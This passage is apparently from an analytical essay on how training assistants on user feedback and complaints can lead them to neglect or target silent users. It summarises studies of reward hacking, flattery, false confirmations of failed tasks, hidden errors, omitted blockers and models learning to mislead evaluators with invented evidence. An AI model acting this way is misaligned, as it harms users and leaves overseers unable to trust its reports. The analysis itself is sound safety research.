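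A user who reads a reply and leaves is therefore recorded as a 0 for all five models. That 0 is a good sign for thumbs-down but a bad one for thumbs-up and for the model that predicts whether the conversation will continue. Intercom, by contrast, would count a similar exit as a resolution. The difference makes some sense, since people visit a companion chatbot for conversation and a support assistant to get a problem solved. But a customer may keep writing because nobody has solved her problem, and someone may leave a companion chatbot because it has upset her.

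The team found that these signals misled their models in several ways. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and click it on the concrete answer that followed, so the models favored wordy answers over clarifying questions. Users also clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. *CharacterFlywheel* links this to the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

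The twelfth version of the chatbot failed in its live test. Active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, after an 18.2% rise for the previous version. The team had been judging progress by how often a reward model preferred a new version's replies to the old one's. For successful versions, this rate was typically between 50% and 65%. For the twelfth, it was 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. The policy had learned to write replies that the reward model overrated. The team has since treated any rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better.

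The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, so this wasn't a clean test of users' reactions as a reward. But the team cited the failure and the biases as its reason for using models of users' reactions only in ranking, and it kept only two of them, one for thumbs-up and one for continued conversation. In ranking, existing models write several replies to the same message, and the chatbot learns to imitate the highest-scoring reply if its score is high enough.

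Ranking limits how much damage a mistaken score can do in one round. If a model writes a certain flattering reply one time in a thousand and the team picks the best of ten candidates, that reply can win at most about ten times in a thousand, however much the reward model overrates it. Repeated rounds weaken this limit. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four candidates, but after around 10,000 training steps their assistant still said goodbye too often. The lower weight on users' reactions in *CharacterFlywheel* may matter as much as the ranking.

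Annotators can also judge conversations in which the user never reacted. This gives quiet users some representation in the data, although these annotators mostly judged how engaging the replies were.

### Silence left out

Discarding conversations without a reaction mostly leads to neglect of silent users, although it looks cautious because the developer doesn't have to guess what silence means. If the shop's assistant gave all 1,000 customers the misleading answer, 555 would react, including only 15 silent users. Silent users make up 10% of the customers but would supply less than 3% of the training data.

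Discarding silent conversations can also reward bad behaviour. A discarded conversation makes similar replies neither more nor less likely, so in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as one with an average score. When a question usually brings complaints, training therefore favours any reply that makes customers give up without complaining. For example, the assistant could keep asking a customer for an order number she has already given until she leaves, and her conversation would drop out of the data. Customers who would otherwise have complained have the most to lose from this. A user who rarely complains is unlikely to lower the score much, so driving her away would do little to improve it.

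As described earlier, Cursor's coding assistant learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues also report a subtler case, in which the assistant learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made to a user's code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The reward never discouraged asking too many questions, so the number of edits would have kept falling sharply, but the team noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

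Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the job, is harder to get away with when real people use the system. A simulated test records a hack as a higher score, but users who are trying to get something done are less forgiving, so every hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. This argument is persuasive when the users are programmers, who can see that a command has failed or that their code hasn't changed. It is much weaker for an overcharged customer who believes what she was told about the charge being a temporary hold, because she doesn't know there is a problem to report.

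### Silence filled in by other people

A developer can also train a reward model on the customers who reacted and use it to score everyone else's conversations. This applies the preferences of people who speak up to silent users. In the shop example, this protects silent users as long as the reward model can't tell the two groups apart. Of the 555 reactions to the misleading answer, 540 come from the 900 other users, who mostly hate it, so the reward model gives it a score of 0.18 for everyone.

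Silent users do worse when their needs differ from those of users who react. Suppose most customers who react want a two-line answer, while many of the silent ones need the steps explained. The reward model would learn that short answers are good, and the assistant would give them to silent users too. Those users wouldn't complain, and collecting more reactions from the customers who already react wouldn't help.

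The protection also weakens if the reward model can recognise silent users. Among the 100, ten thank the assistant for the misleading answer and five complain, so two-thirds of their reactions are positive. The reward model would then learn to predict that apologetic customers, for example, like being told about temporary holds. Hiding customers' names and account details wouldn't prevent this, because the reward model has to read the conversation, which reveals their tone. The *CharacterFlywheel* models relied on a user's earlier mood, which shows that reward models do pick up such cues. A customer who has been polite throughout may get a high predicted score almost regardless of what the assistant tells her, so training would do little to improve the answer.

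Real systems often combine these rules. Han and colleagues counted silence as failure when they trained their reward model, then used the model to score new replies that no user had seen. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's predictions had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the number of hearts in live tests. This is good evidence that the model could predict what heart-givers would do, but it doesn't measure how well the assistant had served everyone else. Wang and colleagues also warn that some responses are more likely than others to draw feedback, which distorts a reward model trained on that feedback.

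### Clarifying questions

The treatment of silence also affects how often a system asks questions, which matter for users who don't say unprompted that something is wrong. The versions of Meta's assistant trained on hearts asked fewer questions, and thumbs-up clicks pushed the *CharacterFlywheel* models towards answering instead of asking. But Cursor's assistant asked too many questions, because asking was a safe way to avoid a penalty.

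Intercom's billing rules count a customer's silence after an answer as a resolution. If the silence follows a clarifying question, Sher explains, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing. This sensibly protects the business that pays the bill, but using the same rule as a training reward would discourage the assistant from asking questions whenever customers might not reply. The woman who bought the lamp might never complain about the second charge, but she might answer if the assistant asked whether it was still on her statement. If she didn't answer, the assistant would have scored better by telling her that the charge would disappear.

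## When silence becomes a reason to harm

A policy learns to mistreat silent users only if mistreating them raises its reward. Suppose it gains a reward *b* by short-changing a customer, for example by avoiding the deduction for a refund, and loses *L* if she complains. If her group, *g*, has complaint propensity *c*(*g*), short-changing her changes the reward by *b* − *L* × *c*(*g*) on average, so a policy that maximises reward will do it whenever *b* is larger than *L* × *c*(*g*).

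A policy that can't tell groups apart has to treat all users alike, so it compares *b* with *L* times the average propensity. This can protect silent users, because the policy can't harm them without also harming users who would complain.

### Two policies with the same penalty

In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 users, 900 complain about a harm half the time and the other 100 complain 5% of the time, so the average propensity to complain is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455. Suppose short-changing a user gains 1 point and a complaint loses 5. (The proportions are the same as when the shop's scoring counted silence as success, with 0.2 points deducted for a refund and 1 for a complaint.) A policy that doesn't distinguish between users would lose 5 × 0.455 = 2.275 points in complaints for each point it gained by short-changing them, so it treats everyone properly.

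A policy loses 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points on average when it short-changes one of the 900 other users, but only 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 when it short-changes a silent one. Since it gains 1 point either way, a policy that can recognise silent users short-changes all 100 of them and nobody else. It ends up 75 points ahead of the well-behaved policy (100 gained, 25 lost).

The service could expect only five complaints, from 0.5% of all users. That is 89% fewer than the 45.5 it could expect when it harmed one user in ten in each group, although it harms just as many people.

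### Raising the penalty

The penalty *L* would have to be very large to remove the incentive to harm a silent user. *L* × 0.05 must exceed 1, so *L* must exceed 20.

| Penalty for a complaint (*L*) | Users harmed by a policy that can tell the groups apart | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | All 1,000 | 455 |
| Between 2 and 20 | The 100 silent users | 5 |
| Above 20 | Nobody | 0 |

A company that sets the penalty by watching complaints could easily stop raising it too early. Complaints fall by 99% when *L* passes 2, and raising *L* further appears to have no effect until it reaches 20.

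Courts face a similar problem with wrongdoers who often escape liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra payment makes up for the cases in which he escapes, so an injurer who is held liable for half the harm he does should pay double the harm each time he is held liable. But a multiplier based on the average victim doesn't deter an injurer who can pick victims who rarely sue. In the example, the average propensity to complain is 0.455, which gives a penalty of about 2.2. That is enough to deter the undiscriminating policy but far too little to deter the one that targets users who rarely complain.

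A very high penalty for complaints also leads the policy to give people who complain freely money they aren't owed. Suppose a customer asks for a refund she isn't owed, and granting it would lower the policy's score by 1 point. With a penalty of 5, the policy should grant the refund if the chance that she complains about a refusal is above 20%. With a penalty of 20, that threshold falls to 5%. If silent users complained only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to protect them. Giving extra weight only to silent users' complaints avoids some of this problem, but no penalty for complaints can prevent a harm that nobody notices.

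### When crime victims stop reporting

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, people offend when the benefit exceeds the expected punishment. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, add the victim's decision to report, since the police can only investigate crimes they know about. The chance of a report plays the same role in their model as complaint propensity does here.

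Gonçalves and colleagues tested the idea on Secure Communities, an American programme that began in 2008 and passed the fingerprints of people booked into local jails to immigration authorities. Many Hispanic residents became afraid to contact the police. The researchers used a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it, and compared counties that joined the programme earlier with those that joined later. The share of crimes that Hispanic victims reported fell by 30%, from about a third, and the share of Hispanic people who became victims each month rose by 16%. The rate of reported crime against them did not change detectably, so police statistics would have missed both effects.

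The programme could also have increased crime in other ways, for instance by putting people out of work. But victimisation rose most in the groups of counties where reporting had fallen most, and the share of arrested people who were Hispanic fell. That fits an increase in offending by people who could not be deported and were now less likely to be caught. A later version, *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), estimates that a 10% fall in reporting increases offending by 7.9%.

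This is good evidence that harm can move towards people who stop reporting it while the number of reports stays flat. But offenders can work out who is unlikely to call the police, whereas a policy has to learn this from rewards and whatever it can observe about a user.

### How accurate a cue has to be

So far the policy has recognised silent users perfectly, but with a real cue it will also flag some users who aren't silent. If a flagged user is silent with probability *q*, her chance of complaining is 0.05*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*). Short-changing her benefits the policy if five times that chance is less than 1, which means *q* must be greater than two thirds.

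When only one user in ten is silent, a cue must be very accurate for two thirds of the users it flags to be silent. Among 1,000 users, a cue that is 90% accurate for both silent users and others would flag 90 of each, and harming them all would lose more than it gained. The cue has to be about 95% accurate to reach two thirds. It would then flag 95 silent users and 45 others, so the policy would also harm those 45, about half of whom would complain.

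A cue can miss most silent users, as long as it is far more common among them than among everyone else. In this example, it has to be more than 18 times as common, so a phrase used by 20% of silent users and 1% of the others would be enough. The policy would then underserve 20 silent users and nine others, and no one else.

The required accuracy also depends heavily on the numbers in the example. With the penalty still at 5, it changes as follows:

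| Gain from a harm (*b*) | Silent users | Accuracy needed in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 | 30% | 82% |
| 2 | 10% | 72% |

If the gain were 2 and 30% of users were silent, harming everyone would raise the policy's score even without a cue, because the penalty would be only 1.825 points per user. A cue would then protect the users who complain readily, since the policy could learn not to harm them.

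### What language models can infer from text

Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran the largest recent test on real conversations, reported in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people stated their own age, gender, religion or background. They then asked an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

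Country was the easiest to guess. When the model guessed Brazil, Nigeria or Pakistan, it was right at least 98% of the time, although it recognised only 53% of the Pakistani users. By these figures, a guess of "Pakistan" was roughly 200 times as common for Pakistani users as for other users, far above the factor of 18 in the example. A guess of "female" was only about six times as common for women as for men. Age was harder still, and the model placed no user over 45 in the right age bracket.

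The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. A policy that relied on such cues would harm people who write like users who rarely complain, whether or not they rarely complain themselves.

Giving a model someone's whole history can work well on social media posts too. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of inferring age and sex from the comments of 208 Reddit users. The simplest method gave the model everything a person had written and was right 92% of the time, though it failed for seven people whose histories were too long. The paper's own method, which was right 85% of the time, traces each guess to particular comments. These comments typically made up about 3% of a person's history, but the model could infer age or sex correctly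 from them alone 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments.

Results on synthetic conversations are less trustworthy because the people who write them, or have a model write them, usually choose the personal attributes first. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and about three-quarters of its first guesses were correct. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that a chatbot's internal activity encodes its user's age, gender, education and social status. On the synthetic conversations behind the claim, a simple classifier given only the text did about as well, scoring between 0.92 and 0.98. When trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, it scored between 0.76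 and 0.90, so it had partly learned the writing style of the model that produced the text.

### From traits to complaint propensity

Knowing where someone lives is useful to a policy only if it helps predict whether she will complain, and demographic differences in complaining are usually modest. One of the largest differences Raval estimates is that all-Black areas have 61% fewer complaints per victim than areas with no Black residents. If people in an area with no Black residents complained half the time, people in an all-Black area would complain 19.5% of the time, just under the 20% threshold below which harm is advantageous in the example. In a half-Black area, the rate would be about 31%, too high for harm to be advantageous.

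Personality is probably more relevant, since an agreeable or anxious person may be slower to complain, but models are worse at inferring it. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used chats donated by 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain. A model trained on those chats inferred personality traits with up to 60% accuracy, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026).

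Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found even less. They gave three models transcripts of interviews with 518 adults about recent emotional and social experiences, and compared the models' personality ratings with the participants' own answers to a short questionnaire. The highest correlation for any questionnaire item was 0.27, so the ratings explained about 7% of the variation in answers to that item. A cue this weak would fall far short of the factor of 18.

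Zhu and colleagues used models that had no training on the task. A policy tuned on complaints is rewarded directly according to whether people complain, so it doesn't have to guess a personality trait and work out what it implies. Training can pick up a combination of wording, timing and topic that goes with fewer complaints, even if nobody has a name for it. None of these studies measured how well a model can predict complaints themselves, so it is unknown how accurate a real policy could be.

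### Memory and long conversations

Weak evidence about a user can add up. Suppose an assistant remembers past conversations, and its ordinary mistakes have harmed a customer several times. If silent users let a harm pass without complaint 95% of the time and other users do so 50% of the time, each harm she doesn't complain about multiplies the odds that she is a silent user by 1.9. Four such harms raise the probability from 10% to 59%, and a fifth raises it to 73%, which is above two thirds. If the record shows how these conversations went, the policy can learn that customers with such a history are unlikely to complain if short-changed, without having to identify the earlier answers as mistakes.

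In practice, the same customer tends to react the same way to similar mistakes, so a fifth episode may add little to the first four. How much history a model needs also varies by trait. In Zaman and Garimella's data, when the model got a user's gender or country right, it typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of the user's messages. For age, it typically needed 70%. Even 5% of these histories was often dozens of messages, more than a customer would usually send to a shop's assistant in one conversation.

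In Zhu and colleagues' study, extending the text from about 100 to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) raised the correlations for agreeableness and conscientiousness from almost zero to about 0.2. Using the full transcript didn't raise the correlations further, and it made the errors larger.

More history can even lower accuracy. When *PACIFIC* (2026) increased the number of a user's known preferences in a model's context from 5 to 25, accuracy at using them fell slightly, from 61.75% to 59.5%. But training can teach a model what to keep. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to condense long histories into a short memory. The model inferred users' unstated preferences better than leading models that read the whole history, while using a sixteenth as much text. A company might build such a memory to make its assistant more helpful, and a policy trained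 on complaints could then use it as a cue.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, examined how memory changes what users reveal. They had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real census respondent, across 80 conversations with a support agent. The agent could consult summaries of earlier conversations in one version but not in the other, although the program saved the summaries in both. At the end, a model correctly inferred 59.3% of the attributes from the records of the agent with memory and 53.3% from those of the agent without it.

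The difference of six percentage points understates how much memory would increase targeting. The agent without memory produced a revealing record but had no access to it during conversations, so it couldn't have treated anyone differently because of it. An agent with memory can use the record when it chooses a reply.

The gap arose because the agent kept mentioning or assuming things about the user, and the user confirmed them or let them pass. Refusing to answer didn't help much, because a refusal can itself hint at the answer. In a version where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than those with it, and after a refusal the model leaned towards guessing that the user had none.

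Kaneko and colleagues also had eight people use the agent for 30 conversations each, about real matters in their lives, and asked them not to state any of eight attributes. By the end, the model had three to six of the attributes right for each person. When the agent mentioned or assumed something about the participants, they left it uncorrected 80% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how assertive they were, because they had been told not to reveal these things, but the study shows how much an assistant can record about people without being told.

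Users rarely decide what goes into such a record. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of the entries in users' memory profiles without an explicit request, and that it had turned passing mentions of symptoms into lasting descriptions of a person's health.

Companies already act on inferences like these, sometimes to protect people. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active, and limits violent or sexual content if so. The limits also apply when the estimate is uncertain. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the signals may include the general topics people discuss, and says the predictions are "not perfect". OpenAI chose in advance what the inference would be used for,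 whereas a policy that finds a cue during training uses it for whatever raises the reward.

### What targeting requires

A system learns to target silent users only if five conditions hold: harming users brings a gain, some users are less likely to complain than others, the system can use some cue to tell them apart, it comes across the targeting behaviour during exploration, and no other penalty is large enough to cancel the gain. If any condition is missing, this targeting doesn't develop, but the outcome can still be bad for silent users.

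If harming people adds nothing to the reward (*b* = 0), training gives the policy no incentive to single anyone out, and the result is neglect or drift. For users who never complain, the reward is the same however the policy treats them, so their treatment may drift as a side effect of what the policy learns from other people. Drift can help them, for instance when an assistant that has learned to explain charges properly to the 900 does the same for the 100. It can equally make their treatment worse, and there would be no complaints to correct this.

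Equal complaint propensities rule out targeting by group, but the policy can still harm everyone, as it would if all 1,000 users complained 5% of the time. Unequal propensities lead to targeting only if they fall on both sides of *b*/*L*, which is 20% in the example. If the 100 users complained 25% of the time instead of 5%, harming them would lose 1.25 points, so the policy wouldn't harm them.

People are also more likely to complain about some harms than others, as Raval's fraud cases showed. A policy could therefore learn to answer everyone honestly about missing parcels, which customers notice, but mislead them about warranty terms, which they may never check. It would only need to recognise the subject of the conversation, without knowing anything about the person.

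Without a usable cue, the policy has to treat everyone alike, and silent users benefit from other people's complaints. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to work out when a cue can matter. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, and the quality of the school affects the applicant's grades. The best predictor uses the school, so its predictions depend on race even though race is not one of its inputs. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so responding to it would not improve the predictions.

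Their general result is that an optimal policy can have an incentive to respond to a trait only if a chain of causes leads from the trait to something the policy observes, and that observation carries useful information about the reward. In the shop, a customer's temperament may affect both her wording and her readiness to complain. The assistant reads the wording, so its answers can depend on her temperament. The university can break the chain by no longer looking at the school, but an assistant can't stop reading its customers' messages. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show only where such an incentive is possible. Whether it exists in a particular system depends on numbers such as *b*, *L* and the propensities.

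Exploration matters because a policy learns only from responses it produces. Suppose the assistant starts out misleading one customer in 10,000, and training covers 50,000 conversations, 5,000 of them with silent users. It would mislead an average of 0.5 silent users during training, so it would probably never learn that misleading them earns more reward. If it started out misleading one customer in 100, it would mislead about 50 silent users and 450 others. Those 500 cases would lower the reward on average, and training might eliminate misleading answers altogether before the policy learned that silent users are an exception.

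Silent users may therefore be safer than the calculation of the best policy suggests, particularly if the assistant starts out honest and is slow to distinguish between customers. But this can't be relied on. In Williams and colleagues' simulated training, the assistant learned to treat gameable users differently even when they made up only 2% of users.

Finally, something other than complaints may penalise the harm. In the example, harming a silent user earns the policy 0.75 points more, so a penalty elsewhere in the score would remove the incentive if it averaged more than that. Annotators' helpfulness scores could supply this penalty if the annotators could tell that the answer was wrong, and so could audits that check how users are treated without waiting for complaints.

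### Harm that nobody intends

"Targeting" may seem the wrong word for this, since nobody at the company wants to harm silent customers and the assistant has no information that they exist. Burglars do choose their victims, and Gonçalves and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that offenders single out Hispanic people partly because they are less likely to call the police. An assistant can refuse refunds to apologetic customers without any similar reasoning about who will complain.

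The difference in reward is enough for training to produce the rule. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly argues that training on human approval rewards whatever wins it, including manipulation, unless something else constrains the system.

Intent still affects what the policy will do next. A policy that has only learned to refuse apologetic messages will properly serve a customer who rarely complains if her message is curt, and it will refuse an apologetic customer who then complains. A policy that has learned to estimate who will complain could switch to other cues when the wording changes, and would be harder to correct. Intent also affects how much blame the company deserves, though the result is hardly accidental if the company knew its scoring rewarded this behaviour and left it in place.

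A more serious doubt is whether silence is the cause. An assistant might serve silent customers badly because it misunderstands their dialect or because they ask harder questions, and would do so even if they complained as often as everyone else. The clearest test is to train the same model again with every user equally ready to complain. If the gap in treatment disappears, the difference in complaining caused it. Researchers can run this test only with simulated users.

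A company could send its assistant the same refund claim in apologetic and in curt wording, and compare the answers. It would also need to test the version of the model from before it was trained on complaints, because that version may already have treated polite customers differently.

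## Failures that evaluators do not notice

Users don't complain about harms they haven't noticed. A policy can therefore raise its reward by causing harms that are hard to notice, such as giving a misleading answer about warranty terms that customers never check. Training can also make errors harder to notice.

### A cancellation that failed

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to cancel a subscription, but the cancellation fails because the billing system is down. She can't see the billing system, so she relies on the assistant to tell her what happened. If it admits the failure, she gives it two stars. If it says the cancellation went through, she would give it five stars if she knew that was true and one if she knew it was a lie. If she thinks the confirmation has a chance *p* of being true, her average rating is 5*p* + (1 − *p*) stars, which is more than two whenever *p* is above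 25%. Most people trust a confirmation far more than that, so training on ratings would favour the false confirmation over the admission. She may learn the truth from her next bill, but only after she has given her rating.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem under the name partial observability. In its model, a person sees part of each of two records of a system's work, estimates how good the work really was in each, and tends to choose the one with the higher estimate. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to make its work look as good as possible to her, which may differ from doing the work as well as possible.

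In the paper's main example, an assistant is meant to install two programs and can suppress error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log contains nothing about the second program, she can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. Unless she is suspicious enough of such gaps, hiding errors earns the most reward. In simulations, the assistant's policy switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

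Lang and colleagues also proved a more general result. Suppose RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly the best one, and what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Compared with a truly best policy that RLHF passed over, the chosen policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes people overrate its work more and scores higher as a result. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to stop people underrating it. A PhD student overjustifies if she spends her whole weekly meeting proving how hard she has worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

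The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. A customer who knew that the assistant confirms every cancellation, whether or not it succeeded, would learn nothing from a confirmation and could rate it accordingly, but real customers rarely know this.

A developer could instead design the training algorithm to account for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the adjusted version found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback could show how she valued the two outcomes. The developer also has to know what each evaluator believes about the things she can't see, and these beliefs differ from person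 to person.

The mathematics does not cover systems that describe their own results, although Lang and colleagues mention one that falsely assures its user that her investments are growing. The failed cancellation is another such case, and so is a failed booking in the experiments with simulated users described in the next section.

### Human evaluators in 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes errors harder for real people to spot. The study used two small models, now several generations old. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs.

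For each task, people judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced them. The 35 people who judged answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and had three minutes per answer. The ten who judged programs were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned extra pay for correct judgments.

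Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on people's judgments of similar arguments and once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Evaluators who made more errors after training |
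|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Answers, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. After training, evaluators accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than chance.

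The evaluators were still careful. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Its wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

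The increase is large enough to matter for complaints. For answers trained on judgments of similar arguments, the share of errors that people caught fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. If half of the people who noticed an error complained, complaint propensity would fall from 29.5% to about 17.5%. In the earlier example, harming a user raised the reward whenever she was less than 20% likely to complain, so this drop would turn a harm that lowered the reward into one that raised it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows mathematically that when two responses earn almost the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other.

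### Obstacles left out of reports

Much newer models also leave failures unreported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out any mention of obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". A user who reads that a task is finished, but not that a file was missing, is in much the same position as the customer with the false confirmation.

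Training on users' ratings would encourage these omissions, but so would an automated grader that sees only the final report, so the omissions don't prove that the models learned from ratings. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which suggests the omissions don't reflect a general decline. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can report obstacles when told to. But an ordinary user has no reason to ask about an obstacle she doesn't know exists.

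Tests may also understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects evaluations to become more misleading, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

### Which errors training finds

An evaluator could miss many errors, but a policy won't learn to exploit all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. Their evaluators were language models that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct one and decide whether to reward it. Such evaluators sometimes accept worthless answers, like a bare claim to be correct.

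An error can earn reward only if the policy makes it and the judge accepts it. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy made each error and how often the judge accepted it when it occurred. They called the product of these two rates the error's exposure. Suppose a policy makes one error in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. That error earns reward in 1.2% of answers. If the policy makes another error in only 0.2% of answers and the judge accepts it 95% of the time, that error earns reward in 0.19% of answers. The policy should learn the more common error first, although the judge is better at catching it.

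The small policy in the study almost never gave worthless answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to give 14 kinds of them at different rates. It then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, each time starting with the kind that had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified the right kind in six of those 12 runs, and the policy's own tendency alone in two. In six further runs with only two kinds of worthless answer, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures, exposure identified the right kind every time.

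A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept a few particular kinds of worthless answer. Fixing one weakness at a time didn't help much. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of answer that the policy had first used to exploit the judge, and the policy began using another kind 10 or 20 training steps later.

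Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method scores eight answers to the same problem relative to one another. By the paper's formula, an accepted answer counts seven times as much when the judge accepts only that answer as when it accepts seven of the eight. If a company trained a support assistant this way, false answers would be rewarded most where honest ones usually bring complaints, as in the failed cancellation, where the honest answer is bad news.

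If exposure works similarly for complaints, training should usually find a harm that most customers don't notice before one that works only on the silent tenth, since the first will earn reward in many more conversations. The narrower harm could still replace the broader one later. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, an error that the judge accepted more readily overtook the one the policy had exploited first.

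### Evaluators of different skill

Customers who are equally good at spotting an obvious harm may differ widely on a subtle one. Suppose that everyone who notices a harm has a 50% chance of complaining, and that harming a customer again raises the reward if she is less than 20% likely to complain. The other figures in this table are invented too:

| Harm | Experienced customers who notice | Inexperienced customers who notice | Chance of a complaint from each group | Customers worth harming |
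|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charge for something the customer never ordered | 90% | 80% | 45% and 40% | None |
| A misleading answer about a warranty | 80% | 10% | 40% and 5% | Inexperienced ones |
| The same answer with convincing invented evidence | 20% | 5% | 10% and 2.5% | All |

A policy that can recognise inexperienced customers gains by giving the misleading warranty answer only to them. Once the answer includes convincing evidence, it can mislead experienced customers too, so the policy no longer needs to tell the two groups apart. A company that compared the groups would then find that the assistant treated them equally, because it was misleading both.

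Wen and colleagues studied only skilled evaluators, so their experiment can't show how such gaps develop. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong evaluator in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, although both were language models. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a verifier model decided which criteria the answer met. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models from different companies then rechecked the results.

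During training, Mahmoud and colleagues repeatedly examined the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. With the weak verifier, the share of this new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The weak verifier had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the model's medical answers from before training, which gave little warning of its later errors.

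The weak verifier kept giving higher scores while the answers got worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mistakes were of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions. Both verifiers gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required claim, or made a related claim instead. If inexperienced and experienced users differ in the same way, a policy wouldn't need a separate trick for inexperienced users. It could use the same trick on everyone and succeed more often with inexperienced users, or learn to use it only on them. These experiments couldn't test whether a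 policy would learn to be selective, because each run had only one verifier.

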